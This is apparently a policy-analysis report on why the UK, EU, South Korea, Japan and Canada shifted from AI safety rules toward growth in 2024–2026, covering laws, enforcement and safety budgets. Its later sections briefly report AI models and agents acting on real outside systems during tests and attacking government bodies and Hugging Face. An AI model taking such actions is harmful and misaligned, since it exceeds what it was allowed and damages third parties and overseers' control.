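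Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British companies building products on American models would fall a step behind if such bans became frequent. According to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Carney thought the lesson was to "build out and diversify". That would be expensive, and Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, about 1% of what private investors put into American AI in 2023. A fund of that size can support useful companies but not replace the American models that British firms and public services already use.

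American practice also gave allies a better argument for testing models. The administration had told them that safety rules would hold back innovation, and then sought access to a model for up to 30 days before anyone outside the company used it. A British minister could now request the same access for AISI without proposing a heavier kind of burden. Washington could reply that it objects to foreign governments regulating American companies, not to governments testing AI. That reply would be consistent with its demands in 2025, but it concerns who should have control rather than whether safety rules hold back innovation.

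Allies also cannot simply rely on the American tests. Under the order, officials assess cyber capabilities, so a model could pass and still be unsafe in other ways. The US government may also not share the results. Chatham House notes that restricting foreign access shut out other countries' safety institutes, which weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, a British law giving AISI a right of access could require a company to do what its own government forbids.

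The EU could face that conflict sooner because the AI Office already has the power to test models on the European market. If Washington barred foreign nationals from accessing a model after its European launch, the developer could not let EU officials examine it without breaking the American order. The developer could withdraw the model from Europe, but the Commission might still want to investigate what happened while it was on sale.

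European officials were already negotiating with Washington. Just after the ban ended, a delegation was in the United States to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The EU and several European governments had recently joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. The Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still seeking access to Mythos. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

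## Competing explanations of the change

Many commentators attribute the turn from safety to growth to American pressure, although few American demands concerned AI safety and the EU refused the main one. At least six other causes are plausible. Each of these seven explanations predicts which allies changed course, when they did so or which rules they eased, so each can be tested.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
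|---|---|
| American pressure | Governments turned after Donald Trump's election and eased the rules that American officials disliked most |
| Weak growth and low investment | Policy changed when growth did, and fast-growing countries kept their rules |
| DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model | Governments turned after January 2025 and relaxed rules so that their own developers could catch up |
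| Company lobbying | Rules softened when companies lobbied hardest, and in the way they asked |
| New governments and ministers | Policy changed when the people in office did |
| Rules that were hard to apply on time | Governments eased only the parts of their laws that were not ready |
| Fading alarm about AI | Worry fell before policy changed, and rules returned when worry did |

### Which decisions came first

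Three dates matter most for testing the order of events. Trump won the US election on 5 November 2024. He took office on 20 January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, so dates alone cannot separate the effects of these two events. JD Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February.

| Date | Decision | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | EU: Mario Draghi publishes his report on competitiveness | None of the three |
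| 8 November 2024 | EU: national leaders in Budapest ask for less red tape | Election |
| December 2024 | Japan: the outline of an AI bill puts competitiveness in its first principle | Election |
| 26 December 2024 | South Korea: the National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | Election |
| 6 January 2025 | Canada: the AI bill lapses | Election |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain: ministers publish the AI Opportunities Action Plan | Election |
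| 29 January 2025 | EU: the Commission publishes its Competitiveness Compass | Election, inauguration and R1 |
| 4 February 2025 | Japan: a study group rejects special rules for large models | Election, inauguration and R1 |
| 11 February 2025 | EU: the Commission withdraws the AI Liability Directive | Same day as Vance's speech |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | All three |
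| February 2025 | Britain: the press reports a delay to the frontier AI bill | All three |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan: parliament passes the AI Promotion Act | All three |
| 10 June 2025 | Canada: the AI minister plays down regulation | All three |
| September 2025 | South Korea: the science ministry proposes a grace period for fines | All three |
| 19 November 2025 | EU: the Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties | All three |

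Eight of the 15 decisions came before Vance's speech, and six of those came before DeepSeek released R1. Two of the six are poor evidence of a turn, because South Korea passed a law that imposed safety duties and Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. The other four show that the EU, Japan and Britain were already moving towards growth.

Some evidence of the change predates the American election of November 2024. Social Europe's *Omnibus to Nowhere* traces the EU's change to February 2024, when 73 business leaders, brought together by the chemical industry, asked for an "omnibus proposal" to correct existing EU regulation. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, published on 6 September 2024, asked whether Britain's new Labour government was giving up leadership on AI safety to become a "domestic AI adopter".

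The order of events rules out R1 and Vance's speech as causes of the early decisions, but not Trump, because governments knew throughout 2024 that he might win the election and they often make decisions months before announcing them.

### Exposure to American pressure

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, calls the change of administration in Washington a major factor. He points out that the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", whereas the group's 2023 code of conduct had asked developers to test for biological threats. But he also describes an earlier turn that Trump could not have caused. In late 2023, when Joe Biden was president and had just issued an order on AI safety, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. France had proposed including such models only 18 months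 before.

South Korea and Japan both rely on American troops for their defence, export heavily to the United States and negotiated under the threat of tariffs in 2025. Yet South Korea brought an AI law with binding obligations into force, while Japan passed one with no penalties. If American pressure alone explained the outcome, the two laws should have been more alike.

The EU's choice of what to postpone also fits poorly with the explanation that American pressure caused the change. In its April 2025 letter, the United States criticized the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Most of the leading developers of these models are American. Yet the EU kept the rules for these models on schedule and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which burden many European companies too.

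*The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish research institute PISM, says that the EU adopted the package under pressure from the United States and American technology companies. In *Europe's regulatory double bind*, Perugini cites two American officials as evidence of such pressure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in digital rules, but this was reported on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission's proposal. The other official complained in April 2026 about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Their remarks may have encouraged legislators to pass the proposal quickly, but they cannot explain why the Commission made it. Perugini concludes that public sources are not enough to weigh American pressure against practical difficulties.

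The American explanation fits Britain better. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that Britain aligned itself with American priorities, citing its refusal to sign the Paris statement and its institute's new name. The name is weak evidence, since Britain changed it almost four months before the United States renamed its own institute. She gives stronger evidence from the international network of safety institutes, which Britain and the United States proposed renaming. The other members at first refused, and the director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The members dropped "safety" from the name within weeks of her article, but for most of 2025 other allies had resisted a change that Britain supported.

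### Slow growth, an old problem

Weak growth cannot by itself explain the change, because it had lasted for decades and the change happened within months. European productivity had been falling behind America's since the mid-1990s, and the EU still wrote the AI Act. Japan was already short of AI investment when its Cabinet Office recommended rules for large models in May 2024. Weak growth is also not necessary for such a change, because the United States had the strongest AI investment in the world and turned furthest from safety rules.

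Draghi's report better explains the timing, because it turned a long-standing weakness into a programme for the incoming Commission. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Commission's digital package as a response to the report. The package was part of a drive to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for smaller ones by 2029. That drive also covered chemicals, farming and companies' duties to prevent abuses by their suppliers. Explanations that concern only AI, such as R1 or fading alarm, therefore leave much of what happened in Brussels unexplained.

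### What governments did after DeepSeek

R1 reportedly cost a small fraction of what American companies spent on comparable models. Its release caused shares in the American chip designer Nvidia to fall, and Nvidia lost more value in one day than any company had before. A government could conclude from R1 that latecomers could still compete if rules did not hold them back, or that they should spend more. The first lesson would help explain the turn away from safety rules, but most of the evidence suggests that governments drew the second.

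South Korea reacted most strongly to DeepSeek. On 4 February 2025 the Democratic Party, then in opposition, held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek shock" (Asia Business Daily, *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought... "GPU Supplementary Budget Gains Momentum"*). Politicians and companies wanted a supplementary budget to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. Two weeks later the government planned to acquire 10,000 of them (Lim, 2025, *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*). On 20 February the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, spoke of a rising "sense of crisis" and of becoming one of the top three AI powers (Asia Business Daily, *Choi Acting President*). But the AI Basic Act proceeded as planned, and the ministry did not propose a grace period for it until September.

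The demand for chips is also odd given the news that DeepSeek had managed with fewer and less advanced ones. R1 seems to have added urgency to what Korean politicians already wanted. South Korea had created its presidential AI committee in September 2024, four months before R1's release, according to Asia News Network's *DeepSeek's advice for South Korea's AI ambitions*.

In an interview reported by Walters, Maitlis and Goodall in *DeepSeek*, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called DeepSeek's work "fantastic, because we have those parts". He said Britain had everything that made Silicon Valley succeed, but the government had failed to coordinate it. He was arguing for a more active state, and had already published a plan for one two weeks earlier.

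France is the most likely exception. Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025) describes a French technology industry shaken by R1 and by Stargate, a planned $500 billion programme of American data centres that Trump announced the day after R1's release. Emmanuel Macron promised to simplify European rules less than three weeks later. But the two shocks came too close together to separate their effects, and France had opposed some of those rules since 2023.

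### What companies spent and whom they met

The digital industry's declared spending on lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The yearly growth rate roughly doubled, from 8% to 16%. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, took the figures from the EU's public register. Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

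The tech industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. In the first half of 2025, companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three each working day in total. AI was the subject they raised most often (MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025)).

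Lobbying grew fastest when the rules began to soften, as this explanation predicts. But lobbyists also have more to do when officials are already rewriting laws, so the turn may have caused some of the growth. The totals cover all digital policy, not just AI. Other industries also spent more. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) found that the largest corporate lobbyists across all sectors spent 50% more in total than in 2020.

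Business has more access to the European Commission than non-governmental organisations do, but the imbalance has been steady. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* found that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access to the Commission represented corporate interests. Non-governmental organisations took part in only 16% of meetings, a share that had not changed during the current Commission's term. Unequal access could tilt every decision towards business, but it does not explain why this Commission behaved differently from the last one.

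Another way to test for influence is to compare what companies asked for with what they got. An analysis in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* found that the Commission's proposals reflected messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta, including easier use of data and exceptions for smaller firms. But some national governments had wanted such exceptions for years, so the resemblance doesn't show who persuaded the Commission. Companies that asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models did not get one.

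The strongest evidence for the lobbying explanation comes from France in 2023. Kraus connects France's change of position to Mistral, which raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister from Macron's party, warned that high compliance costs could "kill Mistral". The well-connected company made a specific demand and the government soon took up much the same position, though it did not manage to keep the rules out of the Act.

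British ministers and senior officials held 161 recorded meetings with the technology industry between July and December 2024, about six a week, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. Stacey and Milmo (2025) calculated in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* that Kyle met people from or close to the industry 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Kyle (2025) accepted the count in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* and replied that meeting technology companies "is the job", though he said it came to about two meetings a week, when 28 in six months is about one. A minister planning to regulate these companies would also need to meet them, so the number of meetings is much weaker evidence of industry influence than a record of what was said in them.

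### New governments and old preferences

Changes of government explain only part of the turn, because several governments changed course while in office. In Britain, Labour promised a law on frontier AI and then delayed it. Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act and the one that proposed postponing parts of it. The Australian government that proposed mandatory guardrails later set them aside. South Korea changed president in June 2025, but the new government kept both the country's AI law and the aim of becoming a top-three AI power.

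Šitera and Eberle (2026), in *Deregulatory avant-garde?*, offer a better version of this argument as it applies to the EU. Their research covers smaller member states that most studies of EU digital policy overlook, especially Czechia. A group of mainly northern and eastern countries known as the D9+ had called for "soft law" on AI as early as 2020, and these governments worked to dilute the AI Act during negotiations. They could go on the offensive in 2025 because the new Commission had adopted the language of simplification and a change of government had moved Germany closer to their view. Šitera and Eberle call this a "tipping point" rather than a turning point because the main change was that the sceptics had grown stronger.

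Their account fits the dates well, and the final law supports it. Germany had pressed for exemptions for industrial AI (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*), and legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The research also found small states aligning with outside powers, particularly the United States or China, to pressure larger European countries, which makes it harder to separate domestic causes from American ones.

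Ministers mostly gave growth as their reason. Kyle presented the Action Plan a week before Trump's inauguration, saying that Britain would use AI to "grow our economy" and had to act "before it is too late" (UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025)). Such statements show what a government wanted voters and investors to hear. Few ministers would admit to acting out of fear of Washington, so the rarer admissions of American influence deserve more weight. Egypt Independent reported that Macron told CNN Europe had to make its rules more business-friendly and "synchronize with the United States". Labour sources gave a similar reason for the delay to Britain's frontier bill.

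### Late standards

If practical difficulty caused the EU's delay, the Commission would be expected to postpone only the duties that companies could not yet follow properly, and it largely did so. The code of practice for general-purpose models was ready by July 2025, and the duties for those models began on time. The Commission had requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but Perugini notes that the EU had still not officially recognised any by June 2026.

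Draghi gave a different reason for the same delay. In a September 2025 speech, quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he called for suspending the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. The Commission's proposal instead made the start of the duties depend on standards being ready, which suggests that the delay in standards did shape the proposal's design.

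The Commission refused a pause in July 2025 but proposed one in November. The standards were late in both months, so their lateness cannot explain the change. The Commission had wanted to see whether the standards would arrive, but companies, member states and the United States kept pressing it between July and November. Late standards also cannot explain the change outside the EU and South Korea, because Britain, Canada and Japan had no binding AI rules to apply.

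### Fading alarm

One explanation is that some of the promises of 2023 came out of an unusual moment, and governments then returned to normal. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's main drafter at the Commission, said that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent. In Kraus's account, the G7's statements were mostly enthusiastic about AI in 2017 and 2018, more worried in 2023, and enthusiastic again in 2025.

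Polling only weakly supports the idea. Ipsos found that optimism about the benefits of AI products rose by ten percentage points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, but by only four in the United States, which turned furthest from safety to growth. People can also find a product more useful without worrying less about catastrophe.

*Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) examines policy documents from the United States, the EU and China, dated 2020 to early 2025, to see what problem each government thought it was solving. The Americans saw a lack of innovation, the Europeans a lack of trust and the Chinese a threat to stability, yet all three softened their approach after 2024. The paper connects this to a revival of optimism, with private investment in AI reaching a record $252 billion in 2024 after falling by 26% in 2022. China's inclusion gives this explanation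 some support, because neither Draghi's report nor a wish to please Trump would explain a change there. But the paper shows a common trend without establishing its cause. It also relies on prominent documents rather than a random sample, concentrates on public-sector decisions, and stops before most of the allies' choices in 2025.

Fading alarm faced a harder test as an explanation in 2026, when AI agents attacked outside systems and alarm returned. Governments talked about safety again and strengthened their cyber defences, but by early December Britain, Canada and Japan had still not proposed a general law on frontier models. Fading alarm may have made the turn easier without sustaining it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries remove safeguards because each fears a rival will dominate AI, and that they keep doing so because it serves powerful interests. If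 this is right, a scare will not restore the rules unless rivals act together.

### The best explanation for each country

Draghi's diagnosis and the growing strength of sceptical member states best explain why the Commission wanted to simplify EU laws. The choice of which part of the AI Act to postpone is best explained by delays to technical standards. Nobody outside the negotiations can reliably separate the effect of company lobbying from that of governments' own wishes, because companies and governments asked for much the same things. American pressure probably added urgency.

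In Britain, the wish for growth explains the Action Plan, which ministers commissioned in the summer of 2024. American politics better explains the delay to the frontier bill, because the Labour sources directly described it as the motive. Ministers who wanted American investment also had an economic reason to please Washington, so the two explanations partly overlap.

Japan has preferred voluntary rules since at least January 2022, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, so its brief interest in binding rules in 2024 needs explaining as much as its retreat from them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the retreat to major countries' change of view. But the study group met from August to December 2024, when the EU's AI Act had just entered into force and Biden's executive order on AI still stood. The government's loss of its majority fits those dates better, although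 a fear of falling behind would fit them too.

Canada best supports the explanation that the turn came from a change of government and minister, since Mark Carney's government could have revived the old bill and did not. But it took office in the middle of a trade dispute with Trump, so its economic reasons are almost impossible to separate from its reasons to do with the United States. In May 2025, Geist suggested a further influence, an "anti-Brussels effect". Canada had modelled its bill on the EU's AI Act, and he thought the European example had begun to put other countries off.

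South Korea shifted the least from safety to growth. Its ambition to be a leading AI power explains its spending better than it explains its AI law. The delay in issuing guidelines explains only part of the law's grace period. Either a wish to protect Korean companies or caution during the trade talks with Washington would explain all of it.

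## How far words, laws, enforcement and money moved

At the end of 2024 no company in the UK, the EU, South Korea, Japan or Canada had duties under a general AI law. Two years later companies in the EU and South Korea did, although ministers in both had spent much of that time promising lighter regulation. The size of the turn therefore depends on whether one measures words, laws, enforcement or money.

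- **Official language** is what ministers say they want to achieve. A real change would be a new order of priorities that outlasts one speech and appears in the plans officials work to. Speeches can mislead because ministers adapt them to their audience.
- **Binding duties** are what companies must do by law. A real change would add, remove or rewrite a duty that applies to somebody. Counting laws can mislead, because South Korea's safety duties for the largest models covered no model when they took effect.
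- **Enforcement** is what officials do to make companies comply. A real change would be a demand for documents, an order, a fine or a decision to give these up. An absence of fines can mean that companies obey, that the law is new or that nobody is checking.
- **Public money and staff** are what a government spends on safety and how many people it employs to work on it. A real change would alter how much safety work officials can do. A budget can grow while its share of AI spending shrinks, so the amount and the share can point in opposite directions.

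| Country and date | Official language | Binding duties | Enforcement | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, end of 2024 | Binding rules promised for frontier developers | No AI law | Testing by consent | Over 150 staff at AISI |
| UK, end of 2026 | Growth first, with more about safety since the autumn | No AI law | Testing by consent | £240 million for AISI over several years |
| EU, end of 2024 | Trustworthy AI, with growing concern about competitiveness | AI Act in force, no duties yet applied | None possible | About 30 staff on the AI Act |
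| EU, end of 2026 | Simpler rules, with warnings to frontier developers | Most duties apply except those on high-risk systems | Formal requests, no fines | 71 staff in the two main units |
| South Korea, end of 2024 | Safety and growth together | Act passed, not in force | None possible | 36 won on AI performance for each won on safety |
| South Korea, end of 2026 | Promotion over regulation | Act applies | Fines and most investigations deferred | 224 to 1 in the plan for 2027 |
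| Japan, end of 2024 | "Most AI-friendly country", with rules for large models under study | Voluntary guidelines | None | No comparable figure |
| Japan, end of 2026 | The same aim, with more about security | Duty to cooperate, no penalties | Advice and guidance | ¥1.1 billion for governance in the 2026 draft budget |
| Canada, end of 2024 | Rules needed for trust and investment | Bill in committee | None | New safety institute |
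| Canada, end of 2026 | Adoption first | No AI law, two narrower bills in Parliament | None | C$50 million to expand the institute |

### What officials put first

Britain's technology department has to list the outcomes it works towards, and that list is better evidence than speeches. According to its annual report, DSIT (2026), the department had three outcomes from April 2025, none of them about safety: economic growth, a more productive government and "empowering citizens". Officials agreed the plan that set these outcomes internally and never published it, so they are unlikely to have written it to impress investors.

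In December 2025, after a change of minister, the department adopted four new outcomes. "Technology you can trust" came third, behind growth and adoption. This put safety back on the list seven months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but officials mainly meant children's safety online. The outcome's only listed indicator is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful content, whereas adoption has an indicator specifically for AI.

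AISI has since moved closer to the centre of government. Computer Weekly reported that under Andy Burnham it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Official language can also make a government sound stricter than it is. In September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Act was "fully enforced", according to KIberblick. The Act's duties on high-risk systems were not due to apply for almost another 15 months.

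### Proposals, start dates and one working duty

One defence of the five governments is that they gave up mainly proposals and start dates, and not rules that were already protecting people. A list of the main retreats largely supports this:

- Proposals dropped or never introduced: Britain's frontier bill, Canada's AI bill, the EU's liability directive and Japan's plan for large models
- Duties postponed: the EU's duties on high-risk systems
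- Penalties deferred: South Korea's fines
- A duty already in application and then weakened: the EU's duty on AI literacy

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component. The narrower definition permanently removed some systems from the high-risk category before its duties had ever applied.

The literacy duty is the clearest exception to the defence. From 2 February 2025, the AI Act required companies and public bodies that provide or use AI to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (original wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy".

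Suppose an insurer buys software that flags suspicious claims, then shows its staff a short training video, but most of them still don't know that the software makes mistakes. The insurer would arguably have broken the original rule, because its staff knew too little and it could have done more. Under the new rule, the video might be enough. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the change as a relaxation of a duty that is still mandatory.

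Weakening the literacy duty probably had little practical effect. The original version required only best efforts, and no authority had a chance to enforce it, because the weaker version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement formally began, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The legislators' reasoning matters more as a precedent. They said the duty was an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms, which extends the competitiveness argument to a rule that already applied.

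The Omnibus also loosened restrictions on sensitive personal data that have applied since 2018, but only for finding and correcting bias. South Korea has kept all the duties that took effect in 2026, and the other three countries had no general AI law with binding safety duties that they could weaken.

A British minister told the Commons in 2026 that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

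More binding AI law was therefore in force at the end of 2026 than two years earlier. But most of the new duties came from earlier decisions, as legislators had passed both the AI Act and South Korea's Act by December 2024. None of the five has since passed a new law requiring frontier developers to test their models. The law also fell short of what governments had planned in 2024. Under those plans, the EU's high-risk duties would apply by now, and Canada and Britain might each have an AI law.

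### Enforcement in Brussels and consent in London

Only the EU clearly moved towards stronger enforcement. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the EU's supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. He says the AI Office's first formal requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

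The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but gave the AI Office stronger powers to enforce other parts of the Act. For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion could owe almost €7 million a day. The lack of fines so far is unsurprising, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only four months old.

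Britain has more experience of testing models but still cannot compel a developer to act on the results. In the Commons exchange about chatbots, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. Her example is a little unfair to AISI, whose tests focus on more catastrophic dangers.

### What governments spend on safety

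AISI is the best funded of the national institutes for which figures are available. The UK government has allocated it £240 million, according to *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* includes that money in the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) spreads over the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same period, it averages £60 million a year.

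South Korea's science ministry planned to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI models, computing and data in 2027, and 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) on safety and trust, according to 박 (2026), *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. That is a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The safety money pays for testing, responses to deepfakes and ethical assessments. The figures come from a spending plan that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained.

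| Budget | AI development and adoption | Safety or governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's science ministry, plan for 2027 | 6.149 trillion won | 27.4 billion won | 224 to 1 |
| Japan, draft budget for 2026 | ¥455.9 billion, development only | ¥1.1 billion | 414 to 1 |
| Canada, strategy of June 2026 | About C$1.95 billion | C$50 million | 39 to 1 |
| Britain, AI plan for 2026–2030 | £1.76 billion | £240 million | 7 to 1 |

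For Canada and Britain, the larger figure covers the whole plan except the institute's money. The table can't be used to rank the countries, because each government drew the boundaries differently. Britain's ratio would rise to about 12 to 1 if it included the £1.1 billion AI hardware plan that a minister described in a Lords exchange in June 2026, assuming none of it overlaps with the £2 billion. Japan's ¥1.1 billion is for AI governance in general, and the safety institute's share is unclear.

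As with Japan's budget, the ratios also compare unlike things, because chips cost far more than the people who test models. One project to buy chips and servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won of the South Korean plan. Cancelling that project would lower the ratio to 84 to 1 without adding any safety work. The ministry classified no spending as safety and trust in 2023, so even 224 to 1 is an improvement by this measure.

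South Korea's AI safety budget is due to rise by 36% in 2027, and its budget for AI performance and infrastructure by 116%. These rates imply 2026 budgets of about 20 billion won for safety and 2.85 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, a ratio of 141 to 1. Safety gets about two of every 1,000 won added to the two budgets in 2027. Safety testing does not need twice the budget whenever the country buys twice as many chips, but the government plainly chose computing power when it had trillions more won to spend.

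### Staff for the EU's AI Office

In early 2024 the European Commission told national diplomats that it had planned no additional financing for the AI Office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, Euronews reported. In May 2024 the Commission planned to staff the office with more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*.

The European Commission's AI Office took about two years to reach that size. In December 2024, the German MEP Voss counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By the spring of 2026 the office had more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). These totals overstate how many people work on implementing the Act, because many of the staff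 promote AI or work on international relations.

The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people just before enforcement began, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Their staff had roughly doubled since Voss's count, while the Commission was promising to simplify the Act. But Voss had wanted over 200 people in these units by the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

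Recruitment was a problem as well as money. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the AI Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The Commission announced an adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, only in summer 2026.

Voss put AISI's staff at over 150 people in late 2024, and DSIT counted over 100 technical staff in 2026. The second figure leaves out non-technical staff, so the two don't show whether AISI grew or shrank.

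### Whether talk and delay are substance

On one reading, the turn was mostly a change of tone, which people who judge AI policy by summit speeches mistake for deregulation. The EU kept its duties on frontier developers and increased the staff who enforce them. South Korea brought its law into force, and AISI continued to study loss of control. Companies also acted on the rules that remained. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic is watermarking text in a way readers cannot notice, OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, and Microsoft has changed its internal risk management. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on marking AI-made content.

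The opposing view is that talk and delay have real effects, because companies plan by the rules they expect. Suppose a firm can prepare for a new duty now for €300,000, or wait and prepare in a hurry for €450,000 if the duty arrives on time. If the firm thinks this is 90% likely, waiting has an expected cost of €405,000, so it prepares now. If ministers' speeches persuade it that the chance is only 50%, the expected cost of waiting falls to €225,000, so it waits, even though the law has not changed. If enough firms wait, few are ready at the deadline, which becomes an argument for another delay.

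The companies in Axios's report also support this second view, because they acted on duties that had not been postponed. Direct evidence that firms stopped work when a delay became likely is harder to find. Many would also have other reasons to continue, such as customers' demands or rules in another country. For example, a frontier developer that must assess serious risks for the EU will not dismiss its safety team because Britain has delayed a bill.

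The view that the turn was mostly talk is therefore strongest for frontier developers in the EU, whose duties took effect on schedule. It is weakest for makers of high-risk systems, where a later date means that people will face untested hiring and credit software for longer, and for Britain and Canada, where frontier developers still have no binding rules because the promised laws that would have imposed them were delayed.

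## Whether putting safety first had become untenable

Politicians and business leaders who put growth ahead of safety rules in 2025 often implied that a safety-first policy had become untenable. This could mean that the policy cost too much, that voters would not support it, or that no ally could sustain it against the United States. The third claim could be true even of an affordable, popular policy.

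### Three claims and what would refute them

| Claim | How its defenders put it in 2025 | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It cost too much | JD Vance said overregulation deterred the people who take risks on new technology, and Mario Draghi wanted to suspend the AI Act's high-risk stage | A country applies safety duties and loses no significant investment, companies or models because of them |
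| Voters would not support it | Peter Kyle said AISI's new name brought it "into line with public expectations" | Majorities want safety conditions even when told what they might cost, and a government that imposes them does not suffer for it |
| No ally could sustain it | Evan Solomon called regulating without the United States and China a "waste of time" | An ally keeps binding rules on American developers despite American objections, and keeps access to their models |

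Kyle was defending a change at one institute, not arguing that voters opposed duties on developers. A more plausible version of the second claim is that voters like safety rules but judge governments on wages and public services.

The allies used the same language, which made all three claims look settled. Tech Policy Press's *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* noted how often the leaders' AI statement of June 2025 used the words "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness".

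### The political effect of the 2026 incidents

Between July and October 2026, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed that their models had acted on real outside systems during tests. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada added to the pressure on British ministers to legislate. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying AI companies had failed to act responsibly.

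Critics of deregulation could now cite actual incidents instead of forecasts. These incidents also made it harder for a country with no frontier developer to treat company testing as another country's concern, because a test in one country could end in an attack on another.

British parliamentarians responded with demands that went well beyond Labour's original bill. Kelly reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones wanted emergency powers for the government to shut down data centres, which he called a "vital safety net". More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

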